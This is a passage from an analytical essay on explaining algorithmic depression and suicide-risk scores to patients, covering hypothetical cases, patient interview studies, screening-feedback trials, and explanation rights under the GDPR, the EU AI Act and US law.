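Suppose Ben, another user of Ana's app, works ordinary hours. He lies awake most of the night, has stopped going out, and is severely depressed. The app registers the same two behaviours for Ben as for Ana, gives each a score of 16, and flags both.

The model and the inputs are the same for Ana and Ben, so a faithful explanation must be identical for both. Ben's flag is true and Ana's is false, but neither they nor their doctors could tell this from the explanation. A better explanation method wouldn't help, because the model has no information that distinguishes Ana from Ben.

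Rationales from language models have the same limit. A model that is wrong about Ana can still quote her accurately, describe real signs of depression, and write as fluently as it does about Ben. Most of the veterans the VA flagged probably had serious entries in their records, such as a recent suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Clinicians could have given nearly all 6,276 of them good reasons for the flag, but about three died by suicide that month. Good reasons for a flag are therefore not evidence that the feared outcome will happen.

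Explanations expose some false flags. If the software shows a school that a sentence in an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* triggered an alert, a teacher can dismiss the alert at once. But a sensible reason doesn't make a flag more likely to be correct.

What can change that chance is a fact that the model didn't have. Suppose 1,000 users show both behaviours, and the numbers are as follows:

| Users with short night sleep and long days at home | Number | Depressed | Share |
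|---|---|---|---|
| Work nights | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Don't work nights | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The chance that Ana is depressed is 60% before anyone asks about work. It falls to 20% once she mentions her night shifts, and would fall further if her doctor also considered her questionnaire total of 6. The explanation doesn't contain this information, but she learns from it that sleep and time at home matter, which gives her a reason to bring up her job. If Ben hears the same explanation, he may have no objection to it, or may recognise himself in it.

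Working nights is a reason to take Ana's flag less seriously. But some night workers are depressed, and she could be one of the 40, so her doctor should still ask how she is.

### What an honest message to Ana would say

Her app should therefore tell her how often its flags are right, as well as why it flagged her. With invented figures, the message could read:

> Your phone data from the past two weeks look like those of many people with depression. This is not a diagnosis. Of every 10 people we flag, about 6 score 10 or more on the standard depression questionnaire and about 4 score lower. You scored 6, so you are one of the 4. We have no evidence that our score is a better guide to how you are than your own answers. We flagged you because you slept little at night and spent long days at home. We don't know why. Night shifts, a new baby or flu could explain this, and we haven't tested the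 app on people who work nights. If you have been feeling low or have lost interest in things, please talk to your doctor, whatever your app score. If the flag seems wrong, tell us why and we will remove it. We haven't shown your score to anyone, and we won't contact anyone about it unless you ask us to. The app can't detect whether you are at risk of suicide. If you are thinking about harming yourself, call your local crisis line now, even if your score is low.

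If the developers trained and tested the app against the questionnaire, Ana's score of 6 makes her flag a false positive by their own standard, which is why the message includes the sentence about being one of the 4. A company that tries to write this message honestly may decide it has no good reason to send it. The message makes more sense for a user who hasn't filled in the questionnaire, and it should invite them to do so.

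The figure "about 6 in 10" also has to come from a study of people like the app's users. A study in which half the participants were patients would make the message look more accurate than it is. If the company has no suitable figure, it should write "we don't know how often this message is right". The promise not to contact anyone also has to be true. A school whose monitoring company may call the police would have to say so, preferably before any student is scored.

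A message about suicide risk needs different numbers. A clinician using the VA's old model could have said: "Of every 100 veterans we contact because of this list, about 5 attempt suicide or die by it in the following month, and about 95 don't. We can't tell which group you are in, so I'd like to hear how you are." Those figures might frighten some patients and reassure others, but patients would at least know what "elevated" meant.

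## How people receive a score and its explanation

Even if a message is honest, Ana may not want it, understand it or benefit from it, or she may trust it too much. She might ask for the reasons behind her score of 16 and misread them. She might also understand them, believe a wrong score more firmly because of them, and feel worse. People often confuse wanting an explanation with benefiting from it, for instance when a company cites patients' requests for explanations as proof that explanations help patients.

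### What patients ask for

*A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight health professionals, a group of AI developers, and 18 American patients who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year. The researchers showed the patients a mock-up of a tool that predicts postpartum depression (depression after childbirth). In the mock-up, an invented patient, Cynthia, had a risk of 32%, just over the 30% at which the tool recommended treatment.

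The patients generally wanted to see every factor behind the prediction, including ones they couldn't change. They also wanted plain words instead of labels from the medical record such as "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy). The health professionals suggested also listing the factors that lowered a patient's risk. Developers could meet these requests because the original model was a logistic regression with only 32 features.

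Most patients wanted a professional to interpret the result, but most of the professionals didn't feel qualified to, and one asked how much time it would take. The patients disagreed about timing. One wanted to see the result online first so she could think before the appointment. Another thought patients should hear it in the doctor's office, from someone who could console them.

Some patients feared that a high score would bring in child protection services, and one imagined officials coming to take her child. A full list of factors wouldn't relieve that fear, because the fear is about who else will see the score and what they will do with it.

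Patients have similar fears about suicide prediction. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients in three American health systems. At first, 42 of them liked the idea of predicting suicide risk from health records, 12 were ambivalent and eight were against it. Thirteen worried, unprompted, that contacting people about their risk could make them anxious or suicidal. One of these patients and 12 others feared coercion or other unwanted consequences, and some of these 13 had already experienced involuntary hospital stays or police checks at home. Patients strongly preferred to hear about their risk from a mental health professional trained in suicide assessment, ideally one they already knew.

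Yarborough and colleagues call the worry about causing suicidal thoughts a misconception, citing a review that found talking about suicide may reduce such thoughts. But the review was about asking people whether they think about suicide, which is different from telling them that a model has picked them out as likely to attempt it.

Two of the three health systems were already piloting a model, but clinicians there deliberately didn't mention it, and patients usually didn't know it had flagged them. Most of the patients who remembered a recent conversation about suicide had found it acceptable. The study therefore shows how patients felt about what happened after a flag, but not how they would react to learning about the flag or the reasons for it.

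For younger patients, confidentiality within the family matters too. Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, surveyed 45 providers and interviewed eight, along with nine young patients and one caregiver. The patients' average age was nearly 23, so their views may not match those of schoolchildren. The patients wanted doctors to get explicit consent before using their records to predict suicide risk, and doubted that a model could detect a crisis nobody had written down. Providers pointed out that some young people wouldn't want their parents to know their risk, including disabled patients whose parents help them with nearly everything. An explanation could reveal more than the score, because it might mention something the patient had told only a doctor.

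Krishnamurti (2026) studied a screener used in pregnancy to predict later depression. Participants were comfortable receiving it through their online patient portal, but a minority had concerns about knowing their future risk. To accommodate them, an app could ask users in advance whether they want to see their scores, and let them open the reasons separately.

### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

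These interviews asked people what they wanted without making them give up much to get it. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, made the cost explicit. They studied two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear from experts and discuss a policy question before voting. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. In each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between three systems:

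- one that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert
- one that gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as an expert
- one that gave no explanation and was more accurate than an expert

| Scenario | Votes for full explanation | Votes for partial explanation | Votes for no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
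| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to deal with an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, the jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came up in. In the other two scenarios, the jurors wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the system.

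None of the scenarios involved mental health, though a company might cite the first two rows as evidence that the public doesn't need explanations in medicine. Several of the jurors' reasons for wanting explanations also apply to depression scores. For example, they thought that data about job applicants and offenders were more subjective and more likely to be biased, and data on Ana's sleep and time at home can be biased too.

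The jurors also chose the unexplained system because they understood it to be better than an expert, which nobody has shown for phone-based depression scores. As van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, simple models sometimes match complex ones, and then people don't have to choose between accuracy and an explanation. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a person under arrest.

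Physicians can seem much keener on explanations than the public, but the difference may be smaller than the figures suggest. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. Physicians may also feel accountable for a decision and want to be able to justify it to the patient.

### Numbers, categories and a misread threshold

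People who want an explanation may not understand the one they get. Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, interviewed 22 general practitioners (GPs) and 23 people in England who had experienced depression, and asked them how a doctor should tell patients their risk of relapse. Some of those who had experienced depression thought "low", "medium" and "high" were enough, because people stop listening when they hear percentages. Most of the GPs found such categories vague and thought doctors should give numbers to patients who ask for them.

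Both groups generally preferred "four in ten" to "40%". One woman found the idea of a group comforting because she could picture the other people standing with her. Everyone liked pictures, such as a grid of smiling and sad faces. Some suggested traffic-light colours, but one woman pointed out that an anxious person might react badly to being labelled "red".

Other evidence favours numbers, at least for gaining trust. In *Visualizing machine learning-based predictions of postpartum depression risk for lay audiences* (2024), researchers used four formats, including words alone and a number alone, to show different risks to women aged 18 to 45. Benda and colleagues, who used the results to design their mock-up, report that participants trusted scores with a specific number more than phrases such as "above average". Participants also preferred a number line to a number alone.

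Participants in the earlier study had trusted and liked seeing risk as a number on a number line. The mock-up therefore showed Cynthia's risk this way, but people still didn't understand what the number meant for her care. One patient assumed treatment would start at 75 or 80 and asked what would happen to those in the middle. The actual threshold was 30%. A health professional understood that Cynthia's 32% was above the threshold but didn't know whether to call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist.

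A 30% threshold looks strange to someone who reads the number like an exam mark. It makes more sense with a reason, such as "we offer help at 30% because the help is safe and we would rather offer it too often than miss someone".

Someone could also misread Ana's severity score of 16 as a 16% chance of depression. Moriarty and colleagues' participants were discussing chances, so their preference for "four in ten" supports telling Ana that about six in ten flags are right, but it doesn't show how the app should present her 16. The participants also suggested tailoring the amount of detail to the patient. An app could start with a short statement and let the user open the numbers, a picture and the reasons.

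### Trust that follows the truth

One patient in Benda and colleagues' study assumed that any result in her patient portal would be accurate for her. Her trust came from where she would see the result, so she would trust a wrong result just as much. Researchers can't detect this problem only by asking people how much they trust a system. They also have to show people some wrong results and see whether they accept those less often than the right ones.

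Suppose an app flags 100 people, 60 of them correctly, and each person decides whether to believe the flag. The table gives invented results for three versions of the app.

| Version | Right flags believed | Wrong flags believed | All flags believed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 66 | 58 |
| Persuasive explanation | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 86 | 62 |
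| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66 | 82 |

The persuasive explanation would score highest in a survey of trust, even though it makes eight more people believe a wrong flag. The survey would show no difference between giving no explanation and giving one that exposes mistakes, although the latter leads to 24 more correct judgements. The number of correct judgements can also mislead. It rises slightly with the persuasive explanation because most flags are right and people believe more of them.

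A good experiment would also include an empty explanation, such as "we calculated your score by analysing your behaviour". This sounds like a reason but gives users nothing to check. If it raised their belief in the flags as much as the real explanation did, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

Explanations can help experts catch mistakes, as the highlighted X-rays did for the radiologists in Hatherley and colleagues' example, but the reader has to be able to check the reasons. Ana can, because she knows about her night shifts. Other users may not know of any such fact, or may feel too low to trust their own objections. In an experiment, language models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict what the models would do, but that isn't enough either. Ana could learn to predict that the app will flag her after every week of nights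 and still believe that each flag is right.

Benda and colleagues note that very little research on explainability has treated patients as the users. Their own interviews recorded opinions, as did those by Yarborough, Dayal and Moriarty and their colleagues. The interviewers didn't give participants a wrong score about themselves to see whether an explanation would help them notice the mistake.

### Does it help to be told?

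The strongest evidence on benefit comes from trials that gave people the result of a depression questionnaire. In DISCOVER, an online trial in Germany, Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, tested whether automatic feedback makes people less depressed. Of the 4,878 people who completed the screening, 1,178 took part in the trial. All of them had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and none had a current diagnosis of depression. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

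- one group got no feedback
- one got the result, advice to see a professional, and general information about depression
- one got the same content, tailored to the person's symptoms, treatment preferences, health insurance and place of residence, among other things

The tailored version named the symptoms the person had just reported, such as low spirits, poor sleep and loss of energy. These symptoms contributed to the total, so this group got something close to a faithful explanation, though mixed with other personal advice.

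The GET.FEEDBACK.GP trial tested feedback on depression screening in 64 German general practices. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 on a screen in the waiting room. Researchers then randomised 1,027 people who had scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis or treatment. In one group nobody received the result, in another only the GP did, and in the third both the GP and the patient did. Staff handed over the feedback in closed envelopes just before the appointment (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*). The patient's letter contained the result, information about depression, contacts for help and a recommendation to mention the result to the GP.

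| Trial | Feedback | Average fall in PHQ-9 score after six months |
|---|---|---|
| DISCOVER | none | 3.4 |
| | general | 3.5 |
| | tailored | 3.7 |
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP | none | 4.2 |
| | to the GP | 4.2 |
| | to the GP and the patient | 4.9 |

Neither trial found a statistically significant difference between its groups. In DISCOVER, feedback also didn't lead more people to seek help or to start therapy or medication. The margins of error make it unlikely that tailored feedback lowered scores by much more than one point compared with no feedback. The general practice trial is compatible with a slightly larger benefit. Telling both GP and patient had an estimated benefit of 0.77 points compared with telling nobody, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 1.60 to a harm of 0.07.

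People who got no feedback also improved by more than three points in both trials. They had joined when their scores were high, and many people with high scores feel better some months later whatever anyone tells them. A company that gave all its users a score and an explanation could see the same fall in scores and wrongly take credit for it.

An earlier trial, *DEPSCREEN-INFO*, had a better result. It gave heart patients written feedback on their PHQ-9 score, and *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening* reports that their depression was less severe after six months. According to *Depression screening with patient-targeted feedback in cardiology*, doctors received the results in both groups, so the trial isolated the effect of also telling the patient. GET.FEEDBACK.GP tested whether the benefit extended to general practice and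 did not confirm it. The feedback in DEPSCREEN-INFO included contact details for a local university clinic. Perhaps that made it easier to act on, or perhaps heart patients respond differently.

Feedback may still help some patients. Kreis and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on costs or quality of life over a year among general practice patients as a whole. It looked more promising for those who had been depressed before and those whose depression was confirmed by an interview a month later. The researchers chose these comparisons after the trial and call them exploratory. If the pattern is real, feedback helps patients more when the result is right than when it is a false positive.

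### Possible harm from a bare result

Feedback may also have harmed some people in DISCOVER. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 948 participants who had followed the study procedures. A month after the screening, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of those who got general feedback, 8.1% of those who got tailored feedback, and 6.4% of those who got none. The difference between general feedback and none was statistically significant (p = 0.01). After six months, the groups no longer differed significantly.

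This could be a chance finding. For each of two kinds of feedback, the analysis covered two outcomes at one time point and three outcomes at two time points, making 16 comparisons. If feedback had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result with p at or below 0.01 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other outcomes showed no sign of harms such as worse depression, more distress about symptoms, or diagnosis or treatment of people who weren't depressed.

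The figure was lower for tailored feedback, possibly because naming a person's symptoms protects them. However, Sikorski and colleagues compared each kind of feedback only with no feedback, and the gap between 12.3% and 8.1% could also be due to chance. The possible protective effect deserves its own trial, because an app that shows only "moderately severe depression" resembles the general version.

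Fewer than 1% of participants reported any negative effects when asked after six months. But people who have suicidal thoughts more often after reading a result may not connect the two, so a company can't rely on complaints to find out whether its scores do harm.

Some people valued the experience even though it didn't reduce their depression. *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025) combines the trial results with interviews of 26 participants. Some said the process made them more aware of their symptoms and helped them feel less alone, while others found it upsetting. They often attributed these reactions to answering the questions, which all three groups had done. The trial could therefore measure only the added effect of receiving a result on people who had just spent several minutes thinking about their symptoms.

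### From a questionnaire result to a score from a phone

These trials are only indirect evidence about behaviour-based scores, because everyone in them had reported the symptoms that produced their result. Participants might have disliked the word "depression", but they would hardly have been surprised that the form recorded poor sleep and low mood. An app can rate a user as depressed when she has reported no such symptoms. Unlike Ana, no participant received a computer's rating that contradicted their own answers.

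The questionnaire is also more accurate than the phone-based models tested on large samples. Sikorski and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 or more correctly classified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. Even so, only 62% of DISCOVER's participants met the criteria for major depression in an interview. A less accurate app would give more people a wrong result, along with reasons that may not reflect how the app reached it.

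How people receive a score also depends on the setting. DISCOVER's participants had volunteered for a study on stress and well-being and got one result on one day, whereas an app may update its score every morning. If the app sends the score to a clinic, an employer or a school, the user also has to worry about how the recipient will act on it, and DISCOVER didn't test the effect of sharing results. GET.FEEDBACK.GP did send results to doctors, but it excluded patients who were acutely suicidal, who include some of the people most likely to fear compulsory treatment.

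Some of these differences could work in an app's favour. It might detect a decline weeks earlier than a questionnaire would, or in someone who would never fill one in. Such a person would learn something new from the score, whereas the trial participants already knew most of what was in their results. But the trials give no reason to assume that new information of this kind leads to treatment. Moriarty and colleagues' participants thought it unhelpful to hear that they were at high risk unless someone also offered a plan.

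To find out whether explanations help, a developer could randomise users to see no score, the score alone, or the score with its reasons. All three groups would need the same access to care, so that the trial tests the message and not the treatment. The developer would compare suicidal thoughts after one month, and depression and help-seeking after six months. The developer would also need to analyse people with false flags separately, because benefits to people like Ben could hide harm to people like Ana in the overall average.

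## What the law lets a scored person demand

European legislators gave people a right to some explanations long before anyone had tested whether explanations help. Suppose Ana lives in the European Union and asks the company behind her app why the app scored her at 16. How much the company must tell her depends mostly on how someone used the score.

### Access to the data, and sometimes to the reasons

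Ana can start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, normally free of charge and within a month. The copy should include the score as well as the recordings behind it, because data that a company derives about a person are also personal data. Ana could then check whether the app recorded her sleep correctly and demand that the company correct any mistakes. She would find it harder to have her score of 16 corrected, because it accurately records what the model produced, even if it is a poor estimate of how she is.

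The right to reasons is narrower. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making and about its likely consequences for them. This right covers decisions under Article 22. Because the wording is "at least in those cases", one could argue that companies owe the same information about other kinds of profiling, but the two leading court rulings both concern Article 22 decisions.

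The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. An insurer's refusal to cover Ana because of her score probably meets the last condition, but an app's suggestion to take a walk doesn't.

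When all three conditions hold, the GDPR forbids the decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A depression score is almost certainly health data, for which a contract isn't enough. The insurer would need Ana's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If it relied on her consent, she could still give her side, contest the result and insist that a human look at the decision.

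### When a score counts as the decision

The company could reply that it only produces a number and that the insurer decides, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this kind of argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had made the argument after a lender turned down a loan applicant. SCHUFA had told the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

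The ruling closed a gap in which the bank made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed to have made no decision. If an insurer rejects nearly everyone whom Ana's app scores above 15, the app's maker is in SCHUFA's position and owes her an explanation. If her doctor sees the 16, asks how she is, looks at her own total of 6 and takes no further action, Article 22 doesn't apply.

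Most of the uses of severity and risk scores described so far would probably also fall outside the right to reasons if they took place in Europe. The US Department of Veterans Affairs leaves contact with flagged veterans to its staff, and the school officials in Kansas dismissed most of their alerts, so they don't seem to have drawn strongly on them. Because the right is strongest where no human is involved, an organisation can avoid it by involving a person.

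That is more reasonable than it sounds, because a doctor who made the decision can at least explain it. But human review can't be a formality, and guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The CJEU has not set a percentage for how often people must depart from a score before they no longer count as drawing strongly on it. A clinic whose doctors follow the app 98 times in 100 would be taking a legal risk if it told patients that the doctors decide.

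### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain also concerns credit. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When CK asked how the agency had scored her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it showed her indicated very good credit, so this account couldn't explain the refusal. The agency wouldn't say more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already told CK enough.

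The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the agency used. It is meant to let her contest the decision, which is also the reason for giving an explanation in the moral argument from error. The agency can't avoid explaining by saying that the calculation is complicated.

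An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different people received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a court could instead accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

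Trade secrets can limit what CK sees, but the data-protection authority or the court decides those limits. The agency must submit the information it wants to protect to that body, which weighs both sides' interests in the particular case. The CJEU found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because, as a general rule, it denied access that would compromise a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. CK could see that hers was wrong because it contradicted the refusal. Ana might not be able to tell that a plausible explanation was false. She could complain to the data-protection authority, which can require a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work. With access to the model, the authority could change Ana's data, run the model again and check whether the results fit the explanation.

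### Would an attribution, a counterfactual or a rationale be enough?

The CJEU hasn't ruled on any of the methods developers use to explain severity scores, so whether they would satisfy the court is open to legal argument.

A short interpretable formula should pass easily if the company explains it in words. Printing the formula and leaving Ana to work it out might not be enough, even though the formula shows exactly how the score is calculated.

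An attribution meets the CJEU's requirements less easily. It at least describes the model that produced the score, but some versions give credit to behaviour that the model never used, such as Ana's phone use at night. That would mislead Ana about which data the company had used, which is the first thing the court wants her to understand. Other versions identify the right data, but she still couldn't learn from them whether more sleep would raise or lower her score. LIME's formula also belongs to a simpler stand-in for the model. A company that presented it as the model's own procedure would be repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake, though the stand-in may be much closer to the truth.

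A counterfactual has the strongest legal support, since the CJEU suggested something very like it. "With typical night sleep, you would have scored 12" is true of the model as long as the developer has run the model with that change. But the court said only that a national court "could" find such information sufficient for profiling like CK's. A company could also pick an unhelpful change, for example by telling Ana truthfully that she would have scored 9 if she were twenty years older and never mentioning sleep. A list of the data used and the results of several relevant changes would be much safer legally and more useful to her.

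A language model's rationale is the least safe of these explanations to rely on alone. If the model had copied a score from its prompt, a rationale about Ana's lost sleep would describe a procedure the model never used. The developer does know which transcript the model received, what its instructions were, and which threshold turned the number into a flag, and can describe these steps truthfully. But they explain little about how Ana's words became a 16, so the developer would still have to change parts of the transcript and have the model rate it again.

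The ruling probably doesn't prohibit opaque models. One could argue that it does, because a company that can't follow its own model can't explain the procedure it applied, and complexity is no excuse. But the CJEU endorsed guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to describe the rationale or criteria behind a decision and needn't disclose the full algorithm. A correct general description plus some reruns may therefore be enough, even if nobody can trace the calculation. If reruns can't produce a stable and understandable account, the company would have no good way to comply and shouldn't use that model to make decisions without a human.

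The company could meet this standard without telling Ana what she most needs to know, which is how often its flags are right and whether anyone has tested the app on night workers. Neither Article 15(1)(h) nor Article 22 expressly requires the company to disclose this. An explanation also cannot distinguish her from Ben, whose flag was correct. Her right to contest the decision lets her bring up her night shifts.

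### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which can apply even when a human takes the decision. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 86* gives it to anyone subject to a decision that meets these conditions:

- The organisation using the AI system, which the act calls the deployer, took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
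- The decision has legal effects, or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, treats it as a fallback for people who can't use the GDPR.

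Annex III's list of AI uses doesn't include depression scoring as such. The table takes examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and its guidance page *Essential Services*, and applies them to severity scores. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-August 2026, according to the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026).

| What the score is for | In Annex III? |
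|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for publicly provided therapy, or who gets it first | yes |
| Assessing risk or setting the price for someone's health or life insurance | yes |
| Sorting messages to a mental health crisis service by urgency, without clinical assessment | yes |
| Inferring moods such as sadness from voice or heart rate | yes, as emotion recognition |
| Finding people who may need preventive care, with no effect on their access to it | no |

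A company can't take its system off the list by adding a human reviewer. The act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as severity classifiers do.

The row on emotion recognition is open to dispute. The draft guidelines count a watch that tells its wearer they are sad as emotion recognition, but not a system that identifies whether someone is sick. Depression is an illness, and low mood is one of its main symptoms, so a voice-based severity classifier could fall into either category. There is a stronger argument that a model using only location and screen time is not on the list, because emotion recognition requires biometric data. Even if a watch that only shows Ana her mood is on the list, it involves no decision about her, so Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation.

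Suppose the law did apply, and a public clinic put Ana on the ordinary waiting list for therapy. The clinic might tell her, "A panel decided this. The app's score put you in the middle group for urgency, and we also read your doctor's letter." This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the clinic could write it without knowing how the app arrived at her score of 16.

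*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from Europe's main consumer lobby, BEUC, argues that the standard from CK's case carries over to Article 86, so people should also learn which data the system used and how those data led to the outcome. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and the CJEU interpreted it in light of the right's purpose, which is much the same in both. But Article 86 places the duty on the deployer, and a clinic that bought the app may have no access to the model. Its wording also concerns the clinic's decision more than the model's calculation. Until a court rules, Ana can't count on BEUC's reading.

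### The gap for medical devices

Software that a company intends for diagnosing or monitoring depression is normally a medical device. The AI Act treats medical devices as high-risk under Annex I, a list of product laws, when they need approval from an outside assessor. Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a severity classifier that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, however much a decision based on the classifier affects the patient.

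The right to an explanation may still cover a medical device if someone also intends it for a use in Annex III, such as allocating public therapy. The amended act recognises such overlaps by specifying which assessment procedure applies when a system comes under both Annex I and Annex III. The European Commission's draft guidelines are less clear. For emergency triage, they place medical devices that meet the conditions under Annex I and systems that aren't medical devices under Annex III, as if no system could come under both. On that reading, a patient could demand an explanation of a decision based on a simple crisis chatbot, but not if the chatbot also made diagnoses. The text of the act should prevail over draft guidance, but no court has settled the point.

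None of this affects the GDPR. If a hospital lets a medical device decide by itself who gets treatment, the patient can still rely on Articles 15 and 22.

### A right that applies before the systems do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. The right it grants therefore formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given consumers.

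But the postponed rules include Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. Ana could argue that she can invoke Article 86 today because Annex III already lists the relevant uses. A clinic could answer that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The clinic's argument looks stronger, because the right covers only high-risk systems. On that reading, the right would have no practical effect until 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system has played a part in a decision about them also doesn't apply until then, and people who don't know about a system are unlikely to ask about it.

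The act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before its rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt. A company that launches its app in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without these duties, apparently including those under Article 86. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a model every month counts as a significant design change, though retraining can change the reasons for a person's score.

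Medical devices have until the later date, 2 August 2028, to meet the high-risk requirements, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Those requirements should give clinics better information about how to interpret a device's output, but they don't give Ana a right to an explanation under Article 86.

### American patients can see more than anyone must explain

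The United States has no general equivalent of either European right, but it has strong rules on access. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids health-care providers and makers of certified record software from blocking access to electronic health information without a good reason. Since these rules took effect in 2021, many hospitals have posted results to patients' online accounts as soon as they are ready. If a clinic uses a depression score in Ana's care and keeps it in her record, she can generally see it.

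The act doesn't require the clinic to explain the score. Ana could open her account and read "16, moderately severe" before anyone has talked to her. A similarly unexplained result may have harmed some people in the German screening trial. A clinician may withhold information to prevent harm, but usually only when there is a danger to someone's life or physical safety. These access rules generally don't apply to app companies that don't work for a health-care provider.

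Clinicians have had somewhat better access to reasons than patients have. A 2024 federal rule required certified health record software to show clinicians details of its predictive tools, such as the data developers used to train and test them. The rule gave patients no matching right, and in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement.

Some American rules require reasons for decisions, but not for scores. Federal regulations require a health plan run by a private employer to state the specific reasons when it denies a claim. If the plan calls the treatment medically unnecessary, it must also explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge. If a plan refused to pay for Ben's therapy because a model had rated him as only mildly ill, he could demand the reasons, and he could easily challenge an answer that only quoted the score. The regulations don't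 specifically require the plan to explain how the model works.

California comes closer to the GDPR. Regulations that its privacy agency adopted in 2025 require businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including those about health-care services, to explain the technology's logic and the outcome to consumers who ask. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, and they exclude medical information that health privacy laws already govern. A Californian might therefore get an explanation from an independent app company that denied them a service, but not from a hospital that used the same score.
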